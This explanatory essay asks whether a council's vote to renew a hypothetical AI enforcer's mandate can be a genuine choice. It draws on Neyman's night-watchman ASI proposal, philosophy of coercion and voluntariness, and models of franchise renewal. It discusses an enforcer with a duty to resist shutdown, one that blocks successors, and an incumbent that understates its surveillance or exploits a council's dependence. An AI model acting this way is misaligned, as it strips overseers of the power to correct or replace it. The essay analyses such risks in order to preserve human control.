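# Indispensable AI enforcers and genuine choice at the renewal of their mandate

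## What is an AI enforcer, and what does renewing its mandate mean?

An AI enforcer is an AI system with a narrow mandate to prevent certain acts, such as invasions or the construction of dangerous rival systems, and enough power to stop even a state from committing them. No such system exists. The idea comes from discussions of what governments should do if someone learns to build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly everything), and writers have proposed versions of it since at least 2011. In some versions, the enforcer would hold its mandate for a limited term, and humans would decide at the end of each term whether to renew it.

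### The night-watchman proposal

Eric Neyman sketched one such system in a forum post, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). According to *Eric Neyman*, a profile page from the AI safety training programme MATS, he is a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which studies the inner workings of AI models. The proposal is named after the night-watchman state of classical liberal theory, which, as Robert Nozick describes it in *Side constraints*, protects all its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does little else. In Neyman's version, countries take the place of citizens and a single superintelligence takes the place of the government.

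The post assumes a world in which several countries are racing to build superintelligence and expect to get there within a year or two, though not necessarily as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It also assumes that developers have largely solved alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue its makers' intended aims. Neyman thinks such a world would still be dangerous. If many people had powerful AI, a small group could release an engineered virus. If only one country had it, the countries behind might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy gain an unbeatable lead. So the leading powers, most plausibly the United States and China, would agree on a document setting out the enforcer's duties and then build the system together, openly enough that each could check for backdoors.

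The first of those duties is to keep the peace by stopping invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism. The enforcer would leave ordinary crime to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the enforcer would warn Russia that the attempt would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the enforcer would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. This would require surveillance, which Neyman wants to keep to the minimum needed. The post adds some less obvious duties, such as blocking early claims to large parts of space and preventing extortion in negotiations between countries. One reader replied that no major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, and another that a global body with a monopoly on violence came too close to global authoritarianism.

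Two further duties affect whether anyone could later remove the enforcer. Neyman regards other superintelligences as the biggest threat to its work, so it would prevent the construction of any comparably powerful system that is not aligned to it, either by blocking the training run or by auditing the result. Neyman also expects the enforcer to make sure it remains by far the most capable AI in the world for as long as it serves. Other AIs could still improve, because as the enforcer improved itself, it could safely permit them to become more capable. But if it does this well, no equally powerful system will exist to replace it, which is hard to reconcile with any plan to keep a rival in reserve.

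The other duty is self-preservation. The enforcer would prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its founders had agreed on in advance. Some such clause is hard to avoid, since an enforcer that any government could switch off would not deter governments. Neyman suggests that amending the system's duties or retiring it should be difficult and require a consensus of the world's major powers. Neyman also suggests that the rule should not name the United States and China, since they may not be the important countries in a hundred years. The post does not specify further conditions for amendment or retirement, and it sets no end date for the arrangement. It also lists looser variants, including one in which an American and a Chinese enforcer watch each other.

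Neyman hopes that the enforcer will be a transition, after which countries might, for instance, form a world government without coercion. One reader replied that the terms of any negotiated exit could depend a great deal on each party's BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), meaning what it gets if the talks fail. When states negotiate today, their last resort is war. If the enforcer bans war, something else has to replace it as the fallback, and the choice of replacement matters a great deal. The reader thought that present property rights without war might work as a baseline on Earth, but saw no equivalent for unclaimed resources in space. The reader also warned that a power that expected to lose from a proposed baseline might object to the whole scheme.

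### Why add a fixed term and a vote?

The reader's point was about bargaining among states, but it applies equally to bargaining over the enforcer itself. The renewing body is the humans or states with the formal right to extend the enforcer's mandate, and the incumbent is the system that holds the mandate when they decide. The fallback, which economists call the reversion point, is what happens if they refuse to renew.

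Under Neyman's retirement rule, the enforcer keeps running by default. If retirement requires consensus, one major power that likes the arrangement can preserve it against the wishes of all the others. With a fixed term, the mandate instead expires on a set date unless the renewing body votes to extend it. Renewal means that vote to extend. If extension also requires consensus, a single state can end the arrangement by withholding its agreement.

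*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same logic on a smaller scale. It proposes AI chips that would perform certain actions, such as very large training runs, only with a cryptographic licence from some authority. If the licence is time-limited, the authority can revoke it by declining to issue another, without having to find or seize the chips. An enforcer is a harder case. A chip can no longer perform those actions once its licence expires, but an enforcer keeps all its power when its mandate expires. Expiry would therefore have to be one of the shutdown procedures that the founders agreed in advance, and the enforcer would have to comply with it. Otherwise its duty of self-preservation would also apply when the renewing body refused to renew its mandate.

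The idea of a limit is older than Neyman's post. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI somewhat above human intelligence, connected to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, that would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out what kind of future they wanted. It would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. The limit followed from the premise that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) would put an enforcer aboard every spacecraft sent to settle another star, and suggests that these enforcers could switch themselves off once settlement is complete and the galaxies have drifted out of one another's reach. Neither scheme includes a recurring vote. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper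 on dividing power among states, companies, people and AI systems, comes closer by listing sunset clauses on AI decision-making authority among its possible checks. Under a sunset clause, a power expires unless a legislature or other body acts to continue it.

One reason to want a renewal vote is that the founders may choose badly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could assure other countries that it will not use advanced AI to override them, points out that a technique for fixing AI behaviour indefinitely could fix poorly chosen or malicious principles as easily as good ones. Forethought concedes that its scheme is a lock-in event, meaning a step that settles matters more or less for good, and that a code too broad and too hard to update could shut off moral and social progress. But if the code is too easy to update, people with bad intentions could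 rewrite it. A vote at long, fixed intervals is one compromise.

The system that comes up for renewal is also not quite the one the founders approved. Neyman's enforcer rewrites itself or builds its own successors, and *Demonstrating Restraint* observes that steering an AI's behaviour so that it persists across many generations is presumably harder than the already difficult task of steering it once. Forbidding self-improvement, as Goertzel largely did, doesn't solve the problem. Replying to *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a forum post about Goertzel's essay, the commenter jimrandomh noted that an AI that never modifies itself can still drift in its values, because the world changes and so do the definitions through which the AI interprets it. A system told to stop "dangerous research" may, a decade later, apply the phrase to things nobody had imagined when the instruction was given. Periodic reviews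 give people a chance to notice such changes.

They might not act on what they noticed. Richard Kennaway, replying to the same post, recalled that Britain's income tax is formally temporary. Robert Peel introduced it in 1842, and it expires every year and Parliament renews it. The example shows that a legal power to let something end can go unused for well over a century, but not that the renewals are empty, since a legislature may renew a tax because it wants the money.

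### What it means to copy a model

Much of what follows depends on whether another system could take over the incumbent's work, and the obvious suggestion is to copy the incumbent. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a program combines with an input to calculate an output. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers little by little over a vast quantity of examples until the outputs improve, and the weights store whatever the model learned.

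A model's weights are a file, so anyone with a copy of it, the software and enough computer chips to run it has a second system that behaves like the first. Such copying is already routine. More than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) commercially available in 2025 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the file, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers cannot recall a model once they have released it, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards by further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international problem for the same reason. Even when developers try to keep weights secret, preventing determined states from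 stealing them may be impossible without government help, according to a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

Copying would make it easy to restore an enforcer after an accident. But each copy would itself be a superintelligence, and a government that obtained one and retrained it would have the kind of system that the enforcer exists to prevent.

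Having a copy of the enforcer also doesn't mean understanding it. An engineer with the weights can run, test and retrain the model and still be unable to say which of the numbers produced a particular decision or what the model would do in an untried situation. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have not yet studied well enough how models function. So a renewing body with the weights could start a second enforcer, but could not tell from them how the first one recognises a hidden weapons laboratory, or teach a differently built system to do the same. If the body no longer trusted the incumbent, a copy would not help, because it would have the same faults.

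### The council's decision

A simpler and narrower case than Neyman's makes the problem of renewal easier to see. Suppose a group of states has agreed that nobody may build superintelligence without permission. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a treaty of this general kind, which would halt dangerous AI advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. In a podcast episode presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued for a related plan, under which the United States and China would agree to slow AI development. Under such agreements, governments do the policing themselves.

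Now suppose that the states hand the policing to an AI system. Their motive, taken from Goertzel's essay, is that as technology advances, smaller groups can do more damage with less money and knowledge, and human agencies fall further behind in monitoring them. The system's only task is to detect and stop unauthorised superintelligence projects. It does not prevent wars or police negotiations. A council of the participating states gives it a ten-year mandate and meets at the end of every ten years to decide what happens next.

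The council has four options. It can renew the mandate as it stands. It can renew it on new terms, for example by cutting back the surveillance or demanding fuller reports. It can replace the incumbent with another system, if there is one that can do the work and that the council has reason to trust. Or it can let the mandate lapse, which leaves no system doing the enforcer's job for a period. A lapse is also the council's fallback if it has no replacement ready. Even a short lapse might matter, because a group that finished a superintelligence during it could copy the weights abroad before a later enforcer started work.

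The council has a formal right to refuse renewal. But if nothing can replace the incumbent and a lapse could be catastrophic, refusing may be worse than keeping a system that does its job badly or abuses its position. The council would then renew the mandate regardless of how the incumbent had behaved.

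## When is a vote to renew a genuine choice?

The council has a legal right to refuse renewal, but it has the practical power to refuse only if its members could tolerate the consequences. Whether they could depends on facts that no treaty can settle, such as whether another system is ready and how many groups would start building a superintelligence during a lapse.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what an agreement is worth when the person who gives it could refuse legally but not in practice. They were writing about subjects, slaves and low-paid workers rather than councils and machines, so their accounts need some adapting. The accounts also lead to different conclusions about the council's vote.

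### The passenger who can leave only by drowning

Some defenders of government by consent argued that anyone who goes on living in a country has tacitly agreed to obey its ruler. David Hume answered in *Of the Original Contract* that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on a small daily wage has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and whose staying therefore does not show that he consents to the captain's rule.

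Nobody stops the council from refusing to renew the mandate, but if a lapse would be catastrophic, its position is much like that of the passenger, whom nobody stops from jumping overboard. The council does vote, whereas the passenger merely stays aboard, and an express vote is usually better evidence of consent than silence. But if the captain asked the passenger every morning to sign a form accepting his command for another day, the passenger would sign it whatever he thought of the captain, so his signature would be very little evidence of consent.

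The founding states also differ from Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard asleep, because they agreed to the enforcer when they could still have gone on with human policing. They resemble the foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws, which Hume considered the truest case of tacit consent. The members who meet thirty years later are more like the passenger. Their predecessors' free choice does not help them much unless one generation's consent can bind the next, which Hume thought republican writers would never allow.

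Hume also argued that a person can give implied consent only if he believes that the matter depends on his choice. Subjects who first obeyed a usurper out of fear come, with time, to think that long possession has given him a title, and then they no longer regard their obedience as a choice. Similarly, after four or five renewals, a council's members might treat the vote as a ceremony, even if a good replacement had become available.

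Hume still did not condemn governments that lack consent. He thought the total dissolution of a government was about as terrible an event as there is, and concluded that authority must often rest on something other than consent. By the same reasoning, a council that renews because it fears a lapse may be doing the right thing, but it cannot cite the vote as proof that it approves of the incumbent.

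### Coercion without a threat

The captain in Hume's example has not threatened anyone, since the danger comes from the sea. For most philosophers, this means the captain has not coerced the passenger either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion traces the modern discussion to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Slightly simplified, Nozick's conditions for coercion are that one party, P, aims to keep another, Q, from doing something, and tells Q that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it. Q must also find this credible and hold back, at least partly to make that consequence less likely.

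Here P is the incumbent, Q is the council, and the act is refusing renewal. The incumbent has not told the council that it will bring about harm if the council refuses. If the mandate ends, the incumbent stops work as the treaty requires, and a third party builds the superintelligence. So the central condition fails, because P would not bring about the harm.

Alan Wertheimer's two-part test from 1987 gives the same result. A proposal is coercive only if the party making it indicates that it will leave the other party worse off than that party ought to be, and the other party has no reasonable choice but to give in. The council's situation fully meets the second condition but does not meet the first. Kiener reports in *Coercion* that almost all theorists require a person or group to do the coercing, not just circumstances. So nobody coerces the council as long as the incumbent makes no threat.

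David Zimmerman argues that an offer can be coercive even if it leaves someone better off than refusing would. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander work at a wage that barely keeps the islander alive. The offer does not look like a threat because it is better than starvation, but the islander is destitute only because the employer prevents anyone from building boats. Zimmerman says we should compare the offer with what the islander would have had without that interference, and that by this comparison it is coercive.

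The council's incumbent exists to stop unauthorised superintelligence projects, and any replacement able to do its job would probably be a superintelligence. The ban therefore probably limits the council's alternatives, much as Zimmerman's employer limits the workers' alternatives by preventing the building of boats. However, the founders imposed the ban themselves, and the council can authorise a project, so the ban alone does not make the incumbent like the employer. It would become like the employer if it obstructed projects that the council had authorised, for instance by raising an unfounded safety objection to every candidate. The encyclopedia entry suggests that the coercion then lies in the obstruction rather than in the offer, and that the dispute over where it lies may be largely verbal. Either way, the council has to look at what the incumbent did to the council's alternatives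 as well as what it proposed at the meeting.

Joan McGregor does not require obstruction. For her, it is enough that the weaker party depends on the stronger, that the stronger can influence whether some serious evil befalls the weaker, and that the stronger chooses to take advantage of this. An incumbent that asked for wider surveillance because it knew the council could not refuse would fit this description, even if it had done nothing to cause the dependence. Zimmerman would call that exploitation. Either way, the incumbent has to do something. The harder case here is one in which it does nothing wrong, leaving aside when a warning about a lapse becomes a threat.

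### Staying because the desert is fatal

In the 1980s the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that a person is forced to do something when he has no reasonable or acceptable alternative, even if nobody threatens him. Cohen was writing about workers who must take a job or go hungry. Nozick had held that such a choice is still voluntary if everyone who narrowed the worker's options acted within their rights. In *The free market, force and choice* (2009), Serena Olsaretti rejects definitions like Nozick's, which make voluntariness depend on who had a right to do what.

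Cohen also imagined ten people in a locked room with one key, which any of them may use to leave as long as nobody else does. Each person is free to leave even though the group as a whole is not. The council's members could be in a similar position. A single state might leave the treaty at little risk while the others kept the enforcer running, and its diplomats could truthfully report that membership was optional. But if every state left, the enforcer's mandate would lapse.

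Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, sets out Olsaretti's own, more exact definition, under which a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the chooser makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable. "Unacceptable" is meant objectively, so going without food, water or shelter would count, but going without champagne would not.

*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells two examples that show how voluntariness differs from freedom. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave because nobody would prevent her, but she stays non-voluntarily, because she wants to leave and would die on the way. Wendy lives in a city behind a wire fence that she could not get through, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she has no wish to go.

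A council with a clear right of refusal and no tolerable way to use it is in Daisy's position. Nobody has coerced it by Nozick's conditions or Wertheimer's, yet by Olsaretti's definition its vote may not be voluntary. Anthony de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, complains that in Olsaretti's scheme people can be forced without anyone forcing them. That may be a fair complaint about labour markets, but in the council's case this feature is an advantage. One can apply the definition by looking only at the council's options and its reasons, without settling whether an AI system can intend or threaten anything.

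Under this definition, whether a choice is voluntary depends on why it was made. A worker who would keep a dangerous job even if safer ones were available does it voluntarily, although she would starve without it. Likewise, a council that would have picked the incumbent over four other good candidates renews voluntarily, even if those candidates do not exist. Colburn adds that when two motives would each have been enough, the choice is still voluntary, since the chooser is not acting only to avoid the harm. A council can therefore voluntarily renew a deserving incumbent that has no replacement. But it is hard for outsiders to establish that a renewal was voluntary, since every council will prefer to believe that it renewed on merit.

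The council's beliefs about a lapse matter just as much. Colburn describes a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber because she wrongly thinks his gun is loaded. Refusing was an acceptable alternative, but she did not know that, so she acted non-voluntarily. A second manager, Grace, opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily because she believes the gun is empty, even though it is loaded. The council could make either mistake. If its only estimate of the danger of a lapse comes from the incumbent, it may renew because it wrongly believes that a lapse would be too dangerous. Even an honest incumbent could cause this error by being too cautious in its forecasts. If the council wrongly believes that a backup would work, it may feel free to refuse when it is not.

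For Colburn, an alternative is bad enough to make a choice non-voluntary only if it would seriously damage the chooser, which includes damage to people whose well-being she treats as her own. A strong swimmer who passes a drowning baby has only one morally acceptable option, but Colburn does not want to call the rescue non-voluntary. Delegates are harder to classify, because a diplomat who votes to renew in order to protect strangers on another continent looks like the swimmer, while one who votes to protect her own country looks more like Daisy. If the council's members represent the people whom a lapse would endanger, they seem closer to Daisy, though Colburn was writing about individuals and does not discuss representatives.

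A renewal can be non-voluntary without being unjust. In an example that Bornschein quotes, Gordon Barnes imagines a guide who meets a lost traveller in the desert and lets the traveller follow him out. The traveller has no alternative, but the guide has done nothing wrong. Olsaretti replied that the case changes if the guide demands ten years of work at subsistence wages, because the guide then sets the terms so as to force the choice. Bornschein objects that the traveller is forced by being lost, which the guide did not cause. Whoever is right, the council might have two separate complaints, that it has no alternative to the incumbent and that it has to accept bad terms. If the incumbent offered to continue exactly as before, the council would have grounds for only the first complaint.

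### Options and exit costs

Formally, the council has four options, from plain renewal to letting the mandate lapse. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, not just many options. He imagined a woman alone on a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. She makes many decisions, but all of them are about staying alive. A council that can choose among six reporting schedules but dares not let the mandate lapse also has many options without an adequate range.

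*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* includes a related formal condition, under which adding an option does not increase the value of freedom if every rational person must rank it below the options already available. By that condition, a lapse that everyone must rank last is formally an option but adds nothing to the value of the council's freedom. The condition is plausible, but the paper's aim is to show that it and four other plausible conditions cannot all be true together, so it would be rash to build a whole theory on it.

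Raz's account also fits the council less well than Olsaretti's. Raz was concerned with whole lives, and a single decision with only one sensible answer does not spoil a life. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* likewise treats a suitable set of options as a condition of autonomy understood as part of a person's well-being, and a council has no well-being of its own. Raz's attention to a long run of choices does apply to the council, because while one renewal under pressure might be bad luck, ten in a row would mean that the states had no say in the matter for a century.

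Frank Lovett's book *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) fits this case more closely because it is about standing relationships. Lovett measures dependence by exit cost, meaning what the weaker party would lose by ending the relationship. Someone who could leave is still dependent if the loss would be unreasonably large. Domination occurs when a party on whom others depend in this way also has more power than they do and can use it arbitrarily, that is, without effective external rules to constrain it. This is true even if the stronger party never abuses the power or wants to.

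Under this account, the council's problem begins well before any vote and persists even if the incumbent behaves well. If the council would never refuse to renew, the treaty's rules constrain the incumbent only because it complies with them. A defender of the scheme could answer that a properly aligned system cannot break its rules, and that this internal constraint is as good as an external one. That is a serious reply if the alignment is certain. But one reason for holding periodic votes was that the founders might have got the alignment wrong, or that it might drift, and in those cases the council could not rely on the internal constraint.

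Lovett's theory does require the dominating party to be an agent. The entry on domination in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual view that only something with a general ability to act intentionally, on beliefs and desires, can dominate anyone. It is disputable whether an AI enforcer has beliefs and desires in this sense, but it clearly has an exit cost, which the council can try to estimate without settling that dispute.

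### Seven removals in 3,516 decisions

An obvious objection is that people rely on anything that works well, and they renew it. A town that has had clean water from one company for forty years has built its routines around that supply, would suffer if it stopped, and votes to renew the contract without much debate. Calling that vote a sham seems to punish the company for being good at its job.

Colburn's account gives part of the answer. A vote to renew is not a genuine choice if every alternative is unacceptable, and each must be unacceptable on its own merits, not merely so much worse than the incumbent that choosing it would be irrational. Suppose the town could hire a second company whose water is slightly worse. Hiring it would be foolish, but nobody would go thirsty, so the town renews voluntarily even if the vote is lopsided.

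From the outside, though, the two situations look alike, as the record of American cable television shows. Local governments gave cable companies franchises to serve an area for a fixed number of years, then decided whether to renew them. Neeman and Orosel (2004), in *Contestable Licensing*, report Mark Zupan's count of 3,516 such decisions during the 1980s. The local government removed the incumbent in seven of them, or about one in 500.

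We cannot tell from the renewal rate whether the cities were trapped without knowing how many of the 3,516 companies deserved to be dismissed. Suppose only seven were bad and the cities dismissed all of them. The system would then have worked perfectly. If instead a fifth of the companies were bad, about 700, the same seven dismissals would mean that the cities removed only one bad company in a hundred.

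Cities did face obstacles to refusing renewal. Neeman and Orosel quote an economics textbook on the Cable Communications Act of 1984, under which a city that wanted to refuse had to show that the company had violated its agreement, and then give it a chance to put things right. Rivals were also scarce. According to one American city's *Franchise Renewal FAQ*, any company may apply for a second franchise, but few do, because a newcomer has to pay for an entire network before it has any customers. Lawyers writing for FindLaw say that some cities accept a company's proposal to avoid a tiring negotiation, while others, which are in Hilda's position, accept because they wrongly believe that the law leaves them no bargaining power.

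Other evidence is less bleak. Prager (1990), in *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets*, surveyed local officials across the continental United States about whether companies broke the promises that had won them their franchises. Some did, but the problem was not severe. Concern for reputation seemed to restrain the companies, while price regulation seemed, if anything, to make the problem worse. Zupan (1989), in *Cable Franchise Renewals*, gives theoretical reasons why bad behaviour at renewal might be the exception, and looks for it in the terms of the renewal contracts. Those terms are better evidence than the renewal rate, because a company that is sure of renewal has little reason not to push for terms that favour it. A dissertation, *Essays in cable television*, did find some opportunistic pricing among Midwestern companies between 1984 and 1992, even though many towns there had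 arranged for a successor to take over the existing network at fair market value.

So the cities were probably less helpless than seven in 3,516 suggests, but it is hard to say by how much. Prager's respondents were officials, who may have been reluctant to report that their town had chosen badly.

Very little of that reassurance applies to an AI enforcer. A cable company that cheats one town may lose business in the next, but an enforcer with a worldwide mandate has no other customers to lose. A town that dismissed its cable company also risked only some months of poor television service. If local governments hardly ever removed an incumbent when the stakes were that low, we should expect an AI enforcer to be renewed almost every time, whether it serves well or badly. We would therefore learn almost nothing about its performance from its renewal record.

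### A licence that lasts for ever because a rival could take it

Neeman and Orosel asked whether a 100 per cent renewal rate could be a good sign. Their model concerns a natural monopoly, a service that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. In each period the firm with the licence chooses between good and poor service, and poor service earns it more. The customers, the regulator and the rival firms can all see which it chose, but nobody can prove it in court, so the regulator cannot enforce quality through the contract.

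At the end of each period, a rival appears and may bid for the licence. Bidding costs a little. The incumbent may respond with its own bid, and the regulator gives the licence to the higher bidder. The regulator uses its judgement only when the bids are equal, keeping an incumbent that served well and replacing one that served poorly.

The regulator must also make the licence worth keeping. Write *h* for the profit per period from good service, *l* for the larger profit from poor service, and *r* for the interest rate per period. Good service for ever has to be worth more today than a single period of poor service:

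*h*/*r* > *l*/(1 + *r*)

Suppose the firm earns 10 a period from good service and 30 from poor service, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Good service for ever is then worth 100 today and one period of poor service about 27, so the firm does better by providing good service. Poor service would have to earn more than eleven times as much as good service to be the better choice.

If the incumbent has served poorly, the rival can offer the full value of serving well for ever. The incumbent has no reason to offer more and loses a tie, so the rival wins. If the incumbent has served well, it will match the rival's bid and win the tie, and the rival will have wasted the cost of bidding. Rivals therefore don't bid against good incumbents. The incumbent foresees this, serves well in every period, never faces a challenge and keeps the licence for ever. An observer would see one firm renewed endlessly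 with no competing bids, and might well conclude that the regulator had stopped doing its job.

The same model has a second solution that the observer could not tell apart from the first. In it, the first firm serves *poorly* in every period, and no rival ever challenges it. Rivals expect that they would have to serve well to keep the licence, whereas the first firm can keep it while serving poorly. The licence is therefore worth more to the first firm than to anybody else, and no rival tries to win it because the first firm could outbid them all. Neeman and Orosel rule this out by assuming that rivals judge an incumbent only by its performance and do not remember the distant past. With that assumption, the good outcome is the only one in which no firm could gain by changing its plan at any stage.

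That assumption matters a great deal for an enforcer, because the first one would have the prestige of having ended a dangerous race, and a council might forgive it for things the council would never accept from a newcomer. Neeman and Orosel note that special treatment need not depend on a name, since rivals can also recognise the original incumbent by how long it has held the licence.

The model assumes many firms with the same technology, but the council may have no second firm. Even in ordinary industries, an incumbent has an advantage if it has already paid for equipment that a newcomer would have to buy. Neeman and Orosel suggest that the winner could compensate the loser, or that the state could own the equipment, but they concede that their scheme may not apply where such costs are overwhelming.

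Ten-year terms would also weaken the deterrent, because a firm could profit from a decade of misconduct before losing its mandate. At 5 per cent interest a year, a firm that faces a challenge every year behaves well unless cheating pays 21 times as much as honesty. If the challenge comes once in ten years, interest over the period compounds to about 63 per cent, and by the same formula the threshold falls to 2.6 times.

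It is also unclear what would replace profit as an enforcer's motive. The threat of replacement disciplines a firm because the firm wants to keep its licence. It would not improve the work of an enforcer that did not care whether it stayed in office, though such an enforcer would be safe to dismiss. One that cared a great deal would respond to the threat, but would also have a motive to prevent rivals from appearing. Designers would therefore have to decide how strongly an enforcer should want to stay in office, whereas economists can take a firm's wish to stay in business for granted.

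### Would the council refuse, and does the incumbent know it?

Neeman and Orosel's two solutions produce the same record of renewals, although the service is good in one and poor in the other. In the first, the incumbent would lose its licence if it served poorly, while in the second it serves poorly and keeps the licence. A test of a renewal therefore has to cover what would happen after poor service, even if the incumbent has so far served well. A usable test is whether the council would refuse renewal if the incumbent performed badly, and whether the incumbent knows that it would. Knowing this only requires that the incumbent predicts the council's vote correctly and that the prediction affects what it does.

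If the council would refuse to renew an incumbent that served it badly, and the incumbent believes this, even a hundred renewals in a row are no cause for alarm, because the incumbent may have earned every one. If the council would not refuse, the vote is a formality, even in years when the incumbent deserves renewal. A council might also be ready to refuse while the incumbent believes it is bluffing. The council would then have a real choice, but that choice would not improve the incumbent's service until the council used it. Or the council might bluff successfully. That would keep the incumbent well behaved for a time, but bluffing is a poor plan against a system whose job is to detect what governments are hiding.

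This test is stricter than Olsaretti's definition. Suppose a council has no alternative to the incumbent but would have chosen it from many candidates anyway. Its vote is voluntary in Olsaretti's sense, just as Wendy stays in her city voluntarily. But the fence would stop Wendy if she changed her mind, and the council could not refuse the incumbent if it became dissatisfied. The council has therefore made a voluntary choice without having any control over the incumbent. It needs that control because the purpose of a fixed term is to let people correct a mistake. In this respect, the test is closer to Lovett's concern with exit cost.

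Applying it takes some honesty, because council members will readily say they would refuse a bad incumbent, much as people say they would leave a bad job. They would learn more by writing down, before the term begins, what conduct would lose the incumbent their vote, and by asking somebody other than the incumbent what harm a lapse in the mandate would do. They could also use Zupan's method and compare the terms of successive renewals. If surveillance grows and reports become less detailed at every renewal, the council is probably not setting the terms. If the council has never imposed a condition that the incumbent advised against, its members have little reason to trust their own account of what they would do in a crisis.

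Suppose that the incumbent misses a dangerous project, which a national agency then discovers by luck, and that it has also understated how many people it watches. The members are furious, but there is no replacement. They renew because they prefer an enforcer that misses one project to a lapse in which nobody is looking for any. The incumbent could have predicted this from the same facts. The members would refuse to renew only if its conduct became worse than a lapse, and its tolerance margin is how badly it can behave before that happens.

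## How does a dangerous lapse give the incumbent power over the terms?

The size of the tolerance margin depends on what the council would lose by refusing to renew. Let *V_I* be the value of the incumbent's conduct over the coming term and *V_S* the value of a successor's conduct over the same term, leaving any catastrophe out of both. *T* is the cost of the transition, *D* is the harm a catastrophe would do, and *q* is the extra chance of catastrophe that comes from refusing. A council that weighs harms by their probability refuses only if

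*V_I* < *V_S* − *T* − *qD*

In this illustration, a well-behaved enforcer is worth 100 a term, and zero stands for conduct that does as much harm as good. The transition subtracts 5, and a catastrophe would subtract 10,000, enough to cancel a hundred terms of good service.

Suppose a successor is ready and would behave as well as a good incumbent, but has never done the job, so switching adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The right-hand side is then 100 − 5 − 100, or −5, so the council does better to keep the incumbent until its conduct does slightly more harm than good. The tolerance margin, the distance from 100 down to −5, is 105. The table adds a case with no successor and one in which the successor has practised the work.

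| Situation | *V_S* | *q* | Refuse only if *V_I* is below | Tolerance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successor | 0 | 5% | −505 | 605 |
| Untried successor | 100 | 1% | −5 | 105 |
| Practised successor | 100 | 0.01% | 94 | 6 |

By this arithmetic, a council with no successor available would be right to renew even if the incumbent did five times as much harm as a good enforcer does good. If a practised successor were available, the council would be right to renew only if the incumbent's performance had hardly slipped.

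Nearly all of the difference comes from *qD*. A successor only half as good as a well-behaved incumbent would widen the margin by 50, and so would half a percentage point of extra risk. A council with limited money should therefore probably spend it on making the changeover safer before looking for a better successor. The margin also depends heavily on *D*, and people who think the catastrophe would be human extinction may find 10,000 far too low. At 100,000, the margin rises from 105 to 1,005 with the untried successor and from 6 to 15 with the practised one. A council that put no upper limit on *D* would never refuse if refusing added any risk.

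### The margin protects abuse more than incompetence

*q* is the risk of catastrophe during a lapse minus the risk with the incumbent at work, so it depends partly on how well the incumbent performs. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over a term is 1% with the incumbent at work and 6% during a lapse, so that *q* is 5%. If the incumbent became so bad at finding secret projects that the chance with it at work was also 6%, refusing renewal would add no risk. *q* would fall to zero, and the threshold would rise from −505 to −5 even though no successor exists.

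So an enforcer that fails at its main task loses much of its protection. An enforcer is most protected when it finds every dangerous project but misuses its position in other ways, such as reading politicians' private messages or ignoring a favoured state's violations when they pose no real danger. Reviews that cover only whether the enforcer stopped dangerous projects would miss such misconduct.

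The council also has to act on an estimate of *q*. If a forecast of the added risk rises from 1% to 2%, the margin widens by 100, which is the whole value of a term of good service. The council could not learn from experience which forecast was right, because it would need hundreds of changeovers to distinguish the two risks and has probably seen one at most.

### A proposal that voters can only take or leave

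A wide margin means that the council would accept bad terms, but not that anyone will propose them. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what happens when one party controls the proposal. In their example, officials in an American school district propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. If the residents vote no, the law sets a fallback, which might be last year's budget or no budget at all. Romer and Rosenthal call the party that writes the proposal the setter and assume that it wants the largest budget it can get.

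The simplest version has one voter, who would like to spend *x* and minds spending too much exactly as much as spending too little. If the fallback is *r*, she will accept any proposal that is no further from *x* than *r* is. The setter can therefore push her up to

2*x* − *r*

If she wants to spend 10 and the fallback is 8, she will accept 12. If the fallback is zero, she will accept 20. She votes for twice the budget she wants because she considers an extravagant school no worse than no school. The setter does not need to deceive her or threaten her with anything beyond the fallback already set by law.

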